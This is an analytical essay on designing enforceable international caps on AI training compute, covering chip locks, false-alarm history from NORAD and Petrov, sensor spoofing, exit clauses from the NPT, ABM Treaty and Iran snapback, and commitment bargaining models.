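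On 9 November 1979, the simulated data made screens show 1,400 incoming Soviet missiles, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents. According to a declassified report held by the archive, the immediate cause was a test scenario that someone had accidentally put into the live warning system. UPI (2019) blames a lieutenant colonel who had access to the wrong machine, while the Future of Life Institute's *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* blames a technician.

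The system then automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as its designers intended. Earlier false warnings had looked odd to the operators, but Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that this one looked exactly like the all-out attack the test was meant to imitate. No automatic check caught the mistake, and people found it only by checking the system further.

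The broken chip cost 46 cents, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*. It was in the equipment that sent messages from NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, to the other command posts. NORAD tested the lines by constantly sending a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos.

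At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American nuclear bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines, then more 18 seconds later. Its officers telephoned NORAD, where nobody had seen any launch. The duty controller still ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The command's screens cleared, then showed missiles launched from Soviet territory. Later, the Pentagon's screens showed submarine missiles too.

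Within minutes everyone had concluded that the data were wrong. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not fit the pattern of an attack, and the command posts were seeing different data. Yet the Pentagon's duty officer called a second-stage conference to end the incident, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

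Three days later, NORAD's engineers were running the system in the same configuration to find the fault when the false alert happened again, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time. Engineers had already changed the computer program to recognise the error if it recurred, but the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to President Carter, reports that the change didn't work immediately.

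Hart and Goldwater were reassured because, in their view, the electronics had failed but "the human part correctly evaluated it". According to a memo quoted in Time, the defence secretary, Harold Brown, told Carter there was no chance that "any irretrievable actions would be taken based on ambiguous computer information". Both assurances depended on people judging the warnings before any weapon was used. The chip lock has nobody to do that. The 1980 record also suggests that such people are useful but can be slow to trust their own judgement. On 6 June, officers who knew that the system was producing nonsense still sent crews to their planes.

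### Petrov and the Patriot crew

On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the Americans would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and the ground radars showed nothing. He later said he had not been certain. The system had apparently misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

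Petrov couldn't launch anything himself, and his superiors might have doubted the warning too, so it's hard to say how close this came to war. But he considered whether an attack with only five missiles made sense, while a device set to respond to five launches would have responded without considering that.

Kahn's machine would not have fired that night, because its trigger was five nuclear explosions on American soil, and nothing had exploded. A trigger set off by the event itself makes fewer mistakes than one set off by early signs of it. This is a reason for the chip lock to act only when a run has clearly passed the cap, without trying to predict which runs will. But the violator then gets more out of its run before the chips lock, so the penalty has to be larger.

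A human crew failed to catch a computer's mistake on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war. An American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. The battery's computer had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew received no signal identifying the plane as friendly, had no working link to the wider network that could have corrected the mistake, and had about a minute to decide. They accepted the computer's classification and fired.

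The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot operators had learned to trust the software, an approach suited to the heavy missile attacks the army had expected. In Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while the enemy launched nine missile attacks. With so few real targets among so many friendly planes, even a very small error rate was likely to kill somebody, for the same reason that most of A's triggers are false.

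Human supervision adds little protection against mistakes when the operator sees only what the machine sees. The Patriot crew could stop the launch, just as Petrov could reject the warning, but they had one radar, one classification and very little time. Petrov and the American officers in 1980 also had radars that were independent of the satellites.

### Requiring two kinds of evidence

The American warning system relies on the same principle. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor and radars track the missile, so one natural event will seldom cause false alarms in both.

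Suppose A and B install two kinds of sensor in each data centre, one measuring electricity use and the other the data traffic between chips. Each kind has a *d* of 80% and an *f* of 5%, and the chips lock only if both report a violation. If their errors are independent, *d* falls to 64% and *f* to 0.25% or less. The response has to rise from 2.67 to 3.14 to make up for the lower detection rate, but an honest state's yearly loss to false triggers still drops from 0.13 to less than 0.01. The share of triggers that are false drops from 75% to 16%. With a temptation of 200, the agreement was impossible with one kind of sensor, but it is possible with two because the limit on *f* is then about 0.9%.

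The protection from using several sensors depends on their errors being independent, and in both American incidents they weren't. The chip that failed was in a part of the system that came after NORAD combined the data from all the sensors, so the number of sensors made no difference. Only the officers who compared NORAD's message with the direct sensor data could see that something was wrong.

Several of the repairs would suit a chip lock. The Joint Chiefs ordered commanders not to raise the alert on computer-generated threat data unless direct sensor data confirmed it, according to a declassified document from the National Security Archive. NORAD removed the missile numbers from its line-test message, built a separate facility for testing software, and installed a screen showing what it was sending to the other command posts, which it could not see before. The GAO, which audits the government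 for Congress, concluded in 1981 that the changes should prevent a repeat of the errors. For A and B, this would mean that test messages never look like violations and that each kind of sensor has its own route to the lock.

The two states also have to estimate *f*. They could run the sensors for some years without connecting them to the chips and count the false reports. If *f* were as high as 45%, the chance of five years without a false report would be only about 5%, so five such years would be reasonable evidence that *f* is under the 48% limit. Equally strong evidence that *f* is under the 1.2% limit would take about 250 years without a false report, and for the doomsday machine's 0.3% it would take about 1,000.

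Adding sensors doesn't shorten the trial needed to measure the error rate if any one of them can lock the whole country. Watching a hundred data centres for three years gives 300 years of data on how often a single site errs, but only three years on how often the country would be locked by mistake. The trial would be much more informative if each report locked only the site it came from, because then the error rate per site would be the one that matters. Otherwise, a government that says its lock has a one-in-a-thousand error rate is relying on its engineers' calculations, which are least reliable about faults nobody has thought of, such as a training tape in the wrong machine.

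### Faked and suppressed signals

Both sides may also try to make the device less accurate. A wants to hide its own violations, which lowers *d*. B may want to fake violations by A, which raises *f*, because B gains when A's data centres stand idle, even if B stays under the cap. If A's concealment cuts *d* to 40%, the response has to be 5.7. If B's fakes raise *f* to 30% while *d* stays at 80%, the response has to be 4, and an honest A loses 1.2 a year. If both succeed, the response has to be 20, and an honest state loses 6 a year for a benefit of 3, so the agreement collapses.

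Patell and Guest compare two devices that an enemy would attack in different ways. An active shield is a weapon that can fire only after its owner has been attacked. To disable it, an enemy has to suppress the signal of his own attack. The other device, which they call automatic degradation, locks or destroys a state's important assets if that state strikes first. To misuse it, an enemy has to fake a signal. The chip lock is a form of automatic degradation.

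Faking a digitally signed message looks harder than suppressing one, because faking requires a stolen key or control of the sensor, while suppression may take no more than jamming. Patell and Guest point out that the reverse can be true for instruments that measure something physical, such as radar echoes or ground tremors, because making a false signal may be easier than perfectly hiding a real one. The same goes for the electricity meter in A's data centre. A signature proves which meter sent a reading, but not that the power went to a training run, so B's agents could switch on enough other equipment to imitate one.

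The designers can defend against jamming by locking the chips whenever a sensor goes silent. A then gains nothing by blocking the sensors, but B's agents can shut down A's industry by cutting a cable. Making one kind of deception harder makes the other easier unless the designers add evidence that neither side can easily tamper with, and the choice depends on which kind they fear more.

Negotiating the trigger is also awkward, because each government has a reason to argue for conditions it privately knows how to fool. Patell and Guest think simple conditions are safer. A weapon that works only inside a certain area has to determine its location, which is much easier than determining who attacked first. The difficulty of measuring the computation in a training run probably falls between the two. Kahn observed that someone trying to evade an arms agreement knows everything its drafters knew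 and has the whole life of the agreement to work out a countermeasure.

An enemy gains more by setting off a larger response. A penalty of 2.5 is hardly worth a risky covert operation, but a permanent shutdown of A's data centres would be very valuable to B, which could cause it without using military force. A state should expect more attempts to fake a violation under a severe lock than under a mild one, so *f* will not stay constant as *F* rises.

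### When it is unclear who did it

A third state, C, might also want the chips in both A and B to lock. Or a company in B might rent computing power in A's data centres and exceed the cap there. The sensors would then correctly report a violation, but the lock would punish the wrong state.

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, studied this problem with cyberattacks in mind. In their model, several potential attackers face one defender, who sees only an unreliable signal of whether an attack occurred and who was responsible. She wants to punish the guilty party and is worse off if she punishes an innocent one. She can raise a false alarm, miss an attack or blame the wrong attacker. Their example of a false alarm resembles the 1979 tape. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to break into its voter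 database, which turned out to be a test by hackers working for the party's Michigan branch.

An attacker in the model weighs his gain against the increase in his chance of punishment, which is the same *d* − *f* as in the chip lock. A suspect who expects to be punished anyway has less reason to refrain from attacking.

Attackers also help one another unintentionally. If one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others attack more too. This is why attackers use false flags. According to American officials, Russian military hackers attacked the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. Baliga and colleagues find that the most attractive state to imitate is one that is aggressive, or whose attacks are easy to detect, identify or copy. If that carries over to the cap, a state with a record of violations and excellent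 sensors is the easiest to frame, because others will readily believe the report.

In the model, fewer false alarms always strengthen deterrence, because they widen the gap between *d* and *f* and make the defender more willing to act on a signal. Better detection can weaken deterrence. In one example, Iran at first misses a third of Israel's attacks, then learns to detect them all but mistakes that third for Saudi attacks. Iran is no longer sure enough to punish Saudi Arabia, so Saudi Arabia attacks more. That makes Iran less sure about the attacks that look Israeli. Eventually it punishes nobody, and both rivals attack at every opportunity.

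An automatic lock can't unravel in that way, because it doesn't depend on a defender's confidence. Baliga and colleagues find that when a defender can commit in advance to a rule for retaliation, every attacker attacks her less often, or at least no more often, even though she makes mistakes. This supports the case for binding oneself. But the best rule can call for less retaliation after some ambiguous signals than she would have chosen without it, because once the rule has deterred most attackers, a larger share of those signals are false alarms.

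The model is simpler than the situation of A and B. It has a single round, the attackers know how good the defender's information is, and retaliation hurts the attacker by a fixed amount. An attacker in the model also can't gain by getting someone else punished, which is C's whole purpose. So the model's result on commitment may be too favourable to automatic devices when a state like C exists.

The advice about ambiguous signals fits the two kinds of sensor well, though. With the error rates used above, and a violation in 2% of years, a report from only one kind of sensor is false about 94% of the time. If the chips locked on a single report, *d* would rise to 96%, but *f* would rise to almost 10%, and an honest state would lose about 0.23 a year, nearly 30 times as much as when both kinds have to agree. A and B would do better to lock the chips only when both kinds report a violation, and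 to send inspectors when only one does.

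## How long should the commitment last, and who can end it?

Even a lock that never acted by mistake could outlive its usefulness. The cap gives A and B 3 a year each today, but it might one day block training runs that a struggling economy needs, or leave both states exposed to a third state that never joined. A new government might also consider the cap a loss, even if the previous one considered it a gain. Before A and B build the lock into their chips, they have to ask how long the cap is likely to be worth keeping.

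### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, gave economists a model of irreversible choices. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates it in its simplest form. The owner of a tract of wild land can develop it in the first period, in the second, or not at all. Development is permanent. Nobody knows yet how much the land will be worth developed or wild, but everyone will know by the start of the second period.

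An owner who develops now has to accept whatever the second period brings. An owner who waits can look at the facts and pick the better option. Waiting is therefore worth this period's benefit from the untouched land plus the average of the *better* of the two later outcomes. A careless analyst averages each outcome first and then picks the higher average, which can never come out larger. The difference is the option value of waiting:

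option value = E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have made the careless calculation.

A and B could make the same mistake. Suppose the only lock available lasts two years, and there is a 40% chance that next year the cap will turn from a gain of 3 into a loss of 10. If they bind themselves now, they get 3 this year and an average of 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.2 next year, for a total of 0.8. If they wait, they race this year and get 0, but by next year they will know whether the cap is good and will adopt it only if it is, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. The mistake is to assume that, because the cap is expected to lose 2.2 next year, they would not adopt it then either. That puts the value of waiting at 0 and makes binding now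 look better.

Waiting isn't always right, because it gives up this year's gain of 3. In the two-year example, waiting is better only if the chance of the cap turning bad is above 30%. With a ten-year lock, a cap that turned bad next year would cause a loss of 10 in each of the nine remaining years, so waiting is better if the chance is above about 3%.

The argument also depends on two conditions that may not hold for AI. Fisher points out that waiting has value only if the decision-maker learns something and can still choose afterwards. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assume the information arrives whether or not anyone acts. But A and B can learn some things, such as how industry copes with a cap, only by trying one. A year of racing may also be irreversible, if one state gains a lasting lead or loses control of a system. The OECD similarly warns in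 its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that both the benefits and the costs of a policy can be irreversible. A government that expects a race to do permanent damage soon should give much less weight to the option value of waiting.

### When the cap stops being worth its cost

Now suppose that A and B have bound themselves, and that each year there is a chance *h* that the cap turns permanently from a gain of 3 into a loss of 10 for both. After *t* years, the chance that it is still good is (1 − *h*)^*t*, so its expected value in year *t* is

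3(1 − *h*)^*t* − 10[1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*] = 13(1 − *h*)^*t* − 10

| Year | Expected value if *h* = 10% | Expected value if *h* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.70 | 2.87 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 2.74 |
| 3 | −0.52 | 2.61 |
| 10 | −5.47 | 1.76 |
| 26 | −9.16 | 0.01 |
| 27 | −9.24 | −0.09 |

The value turns negative once the chance that the cap is still good falls below 10/13, or about 77%. With *h* at 10% this happens in year 3, and with *h* at 1% in year 27. A state that expects a 10% annual risk should therefore bind itself for two years at most, and a lock of five years or more would be worse than never agreeing. If the possible loss were only 3, the value with *h* at 10% would stay positive until year 7.

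These figures assume that nobody can open the lock if the cap turns bad. If A and B could review the cap at the end of each year and drop it if it had, they would suffer the loss for one year at most. With *h* at 10%, ten years of a cap with yearly reviews are worth about 11 in total, compared with about −24 for a ten-year lock. This gain favors short or reviewable commitments, but a state can also use a way out when nothing is wrong with the cap.

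### Why a free exit undoes the commitment

Suppose either state can leave the agreement at any time and have its chips unlocked the same day. The lock punishes a secret run, but A can avoid the punishment by announcing that it is leaving and then starting to train. If B needs a year to restart its own large runs, A scores 5 that year instead of 3, the same gain of 2 that the lock was supposed to make unattractive. B can foresee this, so it can infer from the agreement only that A doesn't want to race at the moment.

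The penalty for leaving must therefore be at least as large as the temptation, which is 2 for A and B. It shouldn't be much larger, because a state may have an honest reason to leave. If A now loses 10 a year under the cap, it will accept any penalty below 10, since it can recover the loss within a year of leaving. A penalty between 2 and 10 therefore deters a state that only wants a head start, while still allowing a state to leave if the cap is hurting it. If AI raised the temptation to 20, no penalty could both deter the first state and let the second recover its loss within a year.

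A state that has decided to race will also choose the option with the smaller loss. If it would lose 7 by leaving and an average of 2 by cheating, it will cheat. B would much rather it left openly, because B would then know. So the expected penalty for a secret run should be higher than the loss from leaving, which argues for a larger response than the 2.67 that deters cheating considered on its own.

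Because B can't collect a penalty once A has left, A also has to hand it over before leaving, or the device has to impose it. A could deposit money or chips with B when it signs, or the lock could keep A's data centres idle for some months after A gives notice. Reputational damage is a poor substitute. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country seemed to gain from it.

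### How long should the notice be?

The agreement can require a state to give notice before leaving, instead of penalizing it for leaving. During the notice period, the cap still applies to that state's chips, and the other state can prepare. Suppose A needs six months of racing alone to gain a lead that B could never close, and B needs nine months to restart its large runs. Without notice, A has nine months alone. Three months' notice cuts this to six, which is just enough. Seven months' notice leaves A only two months, and nine months' notice leaves it no head start.

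A notice period is therefore long enough if it exceeds the time A needs to gain a decisive lead and B can restart within twice that time. Seven months' warning would do B little good if its parliament argued for two years before funding a new run. The notice period has to exceed the time A still needs on the day it gives notice, which could be much shorter than when it signed if A had spent years buying chips, hiring researchers and training systems just under the cap.

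A notice period is worse than an exit price at separating governments that want to race from governments that the cap now harms. A patient government that wants to race loses little by waiting nine months, while a government that now loses 10 a year under the cap loses 7.5. The agreement could make waiting worse for the government that wants to race by releasing B from the cap as soon as A gives notice. But B would then gain from A's departure, and might fake violations to push A into leaving.

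### Exit rules in arms control

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons, is easy to leave on paper. Under Article X, as Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* explains, a member may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have threatened its supreme interests, provided it gives the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice. The state itself judges whether the events are extraordinary, and Article X imposes no penalty for leaving.

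Article X sets no penalty for leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so any penalty comes from other governments. North Korea left the treaty, built nuclear weapons and has lived under heavy sanctions since. Iran has talked about leaving for years. By the end of October 2026 its parliament had registered ten proposals to withdraw, and the country's leaders had not publicly responded, according to UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*, which relays reporting by Al Jazeera. In mid-November a senior member of parliament was still calling withdrawal a national demand, according to *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. Iran was still a member, although the United States and Israel had bombed its nuclear sites. It's hard to know what has kept it in. A state that may leave at any time can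 also use the threat of leaving in negotiations without ever doing so.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles, had a similar withdrawal clause that required six months' notice. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, arguing that the United States needed defences against terrorists and hostile smaller states, and the treaty ended in June 2002. Russia called the decision a mistake and, the day after the treaty ended, declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that had never come into force.

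Six months' notice under the ABM Treaty was enough for Russia because a missile defence that could threaten its ability to retaliate would have taken many years to build. The NPT's three months' notice protects less against a state that already holds uranium enriched almost to weapons grade. A notice clause copied from either treaty would suit A and B only if a lead in AI took as long to build as a missile defence.

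The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed a treaty with much harsher exit terms, which would halt the development of superintelligence. A state that withdraws must spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters and anything else that would help it build superintelligence. If it races to build superintelligence after that, it still faces "protective actions", which escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks to seizing or disabling its hardware. A state that leaves therefore loses the chips it would want to keep, and the penalty grows with their value. But the clause relies on cooperation from a government that has just decided to quit, and if that government has nuclear weapons, it may doubt the threat of force against its data centres, which is the credibility problem Schelling described. The clause also leaves a state with little to gain from withdrawing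 openly. That makes sense if superintelligence would probably kill everyone, as MIRI believes, but it is hard to defend if the danger turns out to be smaller.

### Escape clauses with a price

Trade agreements often let a country break a rule temporarily without leaving. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, studied these escape clauses with a model of two governments in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each period, domestic firms press each government for protection from imports, and neither government can predict how strong the pressure will be. A government that uses the clause raises its trade barriers for that period, publicly accepts a penalty, and then returns to the agreement. Its partner doesn't retaliate, partly because it may need the clause later.

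In Rosendorff and Milner's model of a trade agreement with an escape clause, a government keeps the rule when it would gain less than the penalty by breaking it, and breaks the rule and pays the penalty when it would gain more. If both the gain and the penalty are very large, it abandons the agreement for good. The penalty must be high enough to prevent constant use of the clause and low enough that a government under severe pressure prefers paying to quitting. With a well-chosen penalty, the agreement can leave both countries better off than one without an escape clause, and they argue that many trade agreements would have been politically impossible without such a clause. Countries pay voluntarily because a visible payment preserves their reputation, and the international institution only has to confirm the payment.

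Their evidence also suggests that governments drift towards the cheapest exit. Under world trade rules, a country that uses the main escape clause must compensate the exporters it hurts or accept equivalent retaliation. A country can avoid this by accusing foreign firms of "dumping", or selling abroad at less than fair value. American firms and officials started 92 escape-clause cases from 1975 to 1990, about six a year. American firms filed 77 dumping petitions from 1994 to 1999, about 13 a year. The periods differ, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the model's prediction that countries use less costly measures more often.

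A and B could borrow the idea for a single run above the cap. If A exceeds the cap while B keeps to it, B's score falls by 7 points, from 3 to −4. Their agreement could include a clause that let A make the run if it gave B 7 points in compensation. B would then be no worse off, and A would use the clause only when the run was worth more than 7 points to it, for example to respond to an epidemic, and not for an ordinary gain of 2.

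Rosendorff and Milner note that the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, had no such escape clause. Their model assumes that the game continues after a country uses the clause, which is reasonable for a tariff on shoes but not for a contest that one period of cheating can settle. An escape clause for AI would therefore have to exclude any run that could produce a decisive lead, or have B's inspectors supervise the run and share in the result. Otherwise a penalty of 7 would be far too small.

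### The snapback on Iran

A default rule can decide who has the power to end a commitment. A recent example is the 2015 deal in which Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* endorsed the deal and lifted UN sanctions. The Western governments wanted the sanctions to return if Iran broke the deal, but Russia or China could have vetoed any new sanctions resolution.

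The drafters solved this by reversing the default, through a mechanism that became known as the snapback. If a party to the deal reported "significant non-performance" by Iran, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could no longer stop the sanctions from returning.

Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council, describes their grounds in *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the "Snapback" of UN Sanctions* (2025). Iran had more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit, and had cut back international monitoring. The three governments offered to extend the deal if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for its highly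 enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington, but they concluded that Iran had not taken up the offer.

The Council voted on 19 September on a draft that would have kept the sanctions lifted. It needed nine votes and received four, from Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan (Mishra, 2025, for UN News). A week later, a Russian and Chinese draft to delay the return of the sanctions by six months also received four votes. The sanctions returned at 00:00 GMT on 28 September, as Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025) had reported they would.

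The snapback worked as designed legally, and the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* describes it as a mechanism that "cannot be blocked". But Russia, China and Iran denied that it had taken effect. They argued that the Europeans had lost the right to trigger it by siding with the United States after it left the deal in 2018, keeping some of their own sanctions, and skipping steps for settling disputes. Russia and China added that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and took the subject off the Council's agenda. The Europeans reply that only the paragraphs suspending the sanctions expired, so the older resolutions are in force again, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

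The dispute soon spread to the bodies that were supposed to make the sanctions work. Disagreement over who should lead the Iran sanctions committee helped delay the appointment of leaders for all the Council's subsidiary bodies by eight months, the longest such delay in the Council's history, according to Massoud's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026). In September 2026 the Iran committee still had no chair and no expert panel (The National, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026). On 17 September the United States asked the Council to renew the panel's mandate. Eleven members voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed it (Anadolu Agency, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*). Although the drafters had protected the return of the sanctions from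 a veto, a veto could still block the appointment of the experts who would report violations.

A and B's lock is less exposed to this, because the chips enforce the cap themselves and no rival can stall them by leaving a committee without a chair. But the lock still needs inspectors to check the chips and engineers to repair the sensors, and their work is as exposed as the Iran panel. If each year's inspectors need fresh approval from both states, either state can slowly disable the lock by refusing. Besides paying for inspections in advance, the agreement should let existing inspectors stay until both states agree on new ones.

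The expiry date also put pressure on the Europeans. The countdown took 30 days and the expiry date was 18 October, so they had to act by 18 September or lose the power to act. Iran's agreement with the international inspectors came on about 9 September and contained no deadlines, so the Europeans could not wait to see whether Iran would carry it out. If A and B set an end date for their agreement, they should settle any extension well before that date, so that neither has to choose between punishing too early and never punishing.

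### Two keys

A and B have to choose their own default. If the cap expires every few years unless both renew it, either state can end it without penalty by doing nothing. Because the expiry date is known in advance, a state that plans to race can time its preparations for it.

If instead the cap continues until both states agree to end it, neither can revoke its commitment alone. The rule that any change to the chips needs a key from each state, which stops A from deleting the lock overnight, would work here too. If the cap turned into a loss of 10 for both, both would use their keys. With *h* at 10%, they would keep most of the gain from yearly reviews without letting a state leave merely because it wants to race.

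Two keys, which require both governments to consent before the cap ends, work badly when the cap hurts only one of them. If it costs A 10 a year while B still gains 3, B can demand almost 10 a year for its consent. An exit price fixed in advance limits this demand, because A will never pay B more than it would pay to leave without B's consent. Two keys with an exit price of 7 would handle both cases reasonably well, as long as the temptation to race stays well below 7. The two governments could also agree to drop the cap and race, and the rest of the world would have no say.

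### Why AI rules age quickly

A rule about AI is likely to have a higher *h* than a rule about missiles. Governments fear what a trained system can do, but they cap the computation used to train it because a machine can measure that. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less computation, so a fixed cap gradually permits more dangerous systems.

Suppose the cap is 100 units of computation and a training run becomes dangerous at 300. If better methods halve the computation needed every year, the danger point falls to 150 after one year and 75 after two, passing below the cap after about 19 months. Each state could then legally train a system that the agreement was meant to prevent, even though the lock still worked and the sensors detected no violations. If the halving took two years, the danger point would reach the cap after a little over three years.

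MIRI acknowledges this problem in its proposal. It warns that research in states outside the treaty could reduce the size of the clusters needed for dangerous work and, in the extreme case, cancel out the members' advantage in chips, though it expects that to take a state with few chips many years. It would let the treaty's technical body change the thresholds at once when delay would be dangerous. The change would hold for 30 days unless the treaty's council objected, so, as with the snapback, opponents would have to find the votes to block it.

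The cap can also become too strict. As chips get cheaper, ordinary companies will want runs that only the largest laboratories could once afford, and a limit that used to affect a handful of projects will begin to hold back medicine and industry. A gain of 3 could then turn into a loss of 10 even if nobody cheats.

Time also helps a cheat. According to the extracts in Wohlstetter, Kahn wrote that an evader has the whole life of the agreement to find a countermeasure and also "has the benefits of later research and development". A cheat under an AI agreement has an unusual advantage, because he can train a more capable AI system without breaking the cap, and that system might help him find new ways around the sensors.

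The drafters could write a schedule into the chips, so that the cap falls by half each year. If their forecast is right, the cap stays at the same fraction of the danger point. If the computation needed for a dangerous run halves only every two years, then after four years the cap is 6.25 units and the danger point is 75, so the rule forbids runs just over a twelfth of the dangerous size. If progress is faster than they forecast, the cap still becomes unsafe.

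A committee could correct such errors, but a committee that can raise the cap can also abolish it, and each state will suspect the other of pressing for changes that suit its own industry. One compromise is to make tightening easier than loosening. The technical experts could lower the cap by up to half in a year on their own, while any increase would need both governments' keys. A mistaken reduction would prevent some profitable runs until both governments agreed to reverse it, and no single official could quietly remove the cap.

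## How will the other side react to the commitment?

Kahn expected the Soviets to answer the criminal code of his Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine with a machine and a code of their own. Each side would hurry to publish first, and the two codes would almost certainly conflict, because the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side from building a Doomsday Machine. He also thought many people would see building one as the most provocative thing a country could do short of attacking, and some would find it even more provocative than an attack.

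A and B could have a milder version of the same problem before they sign anything. Suppose A's parliament forbids its government by law to accept any cap above 100 units of computation, because A's companies train good systems with small runs. B's companies need larger runs, so B's parliament forbids its government to accept any cap below 200. Each parliament hoped to force the other government to give way, but now the two governments can't legally agree on any cap.

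### When two commitments cross

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If two people there are haggling and each knows the other's limit, the first to name a price with those words wins, because the other can only take it or leave it. Schelling then has them bargain by letter, where a letter binds its writer when he signs it but the other person learns of it only when it arrives. Both may sign before either letter arrives, and then there is no sale because neither can accept the other's price.

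Someone who can't receive letters has an advantage, because news of the other side's commitment can't stop him from making his own. If the other side knows this, only its own restraint can prevent a deadlock. A government is in a similar position when its parliament has passed a law committing it and gone home for the summer.

Once both sides have committed to incompatible positions, both want a way out, but they disagree about which one, since each leads to a different deal. Schelling suggests helping the opponent to reinterpret his commitment, so that he can give way without seeming to. Diplomats can do this because treaties and speeches contain vague words. But a chip that enforces a cap of 100 units will treat a run of 120 as a violation, even if the run respects the spirit of the cap. A and B should settle their terms before they write them into hardware, because no one can reinterpret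 them afterwards.

### How rational states can bargain their way into a race

In 1982 the economist Vincent Crawford showed that sensible negotiators might see this danger and still not avoid it. In his model, two bargainers make their demands at the same time, and each learns only afterwards how much he would lose by backing down. A large demand is a gamble that the other side will lose less by giving in than by holding out. Sometimes both would lose too much by backing down, and the talks fail although both understood the risk from the start.

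Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) found that talks can fail even without that uncertainty. In A and B's case, the cap is worth 6 points a year to the two states together. They have split this equally so far, but details of the agreement, such as which chips count or who pays for inspections, could shift the benefit from one to the other. Suppose each can pass a law, at a cost of 0.1 points, that forbids its government to accept less than almost all of the 6. If neither passes the law, they split the benefit equally. If only one does, the other accepts the small remainder, because it is slightly better than a race.

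| | B stays flexible | B demands everything |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 5.9 |
| **A demands everything** | A 5.9, B 0 | A −0.1, B −0.1 |

A does better by demanding everything if B stays flexible, and by staying flexible if B demands everything. So one state could take everything while the other lets it, but nothing in their situation determines which. If neither has any claim to go first, each has to guess what the other will do. Let *r* be the chance that the other state demands everything. Demanding everything is worth 6(1 − *r*) − 0.1, and staying flexible is worth 3(1 − *r*). These are equal when *r* is about 97%, and the only equilibrium in which A and B behave alike is for each to demand everything with that probability. Both states then pass the law about 93% of the time, in which case the talks fail. On average each gets 0.1, compared with 3 if both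 stayed flexible.

It would be unstable for both sides to commit to an equal split, though it would seem safer. If B has committed to half, A can save the 0.1 by staying flexible and still get its half. And if A stays flexible, B does better by demanding everything. Ellingsen and Miettinen conclude that when commitments are cheap and irrevocable, the only alternative to costly conflict is a very unequal relationship in which one side has authority over the other.

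A later model allows attempts at commitment to fail. In it, both sides always try to commit, and the talks fail whenever both succeed. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, the talks fail 25% of the time, and if each has a 90% chance, they fail 81% of the time. A more reliable way to commit therefore makes it more likely that two states will commit to incompatible demands. A rule that nobody can remove from a chip would be an unusually reliable way to commit.

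The result is less gloomy if the parties can still back down by accepting a penalty. In *Bargaining with uncertain commitment*, Dutta studies bargainers who don't know the size of this penalty when they make their demands but learn it before deciding whether to stick to them. If the penalty is either zero or greater than the value of the whole prize, the talks can still fail. If it can fall anywhere in a range, failure is much harder to produce. A modest demand leaves the rival something to gain by giving way, so the rival has less reason to stand firm than it would against a greedy demand, when it has nothing to lose. This is a reason for A and B to commit through laws they can repeal, rather than through hardware, while they are still negotiating.

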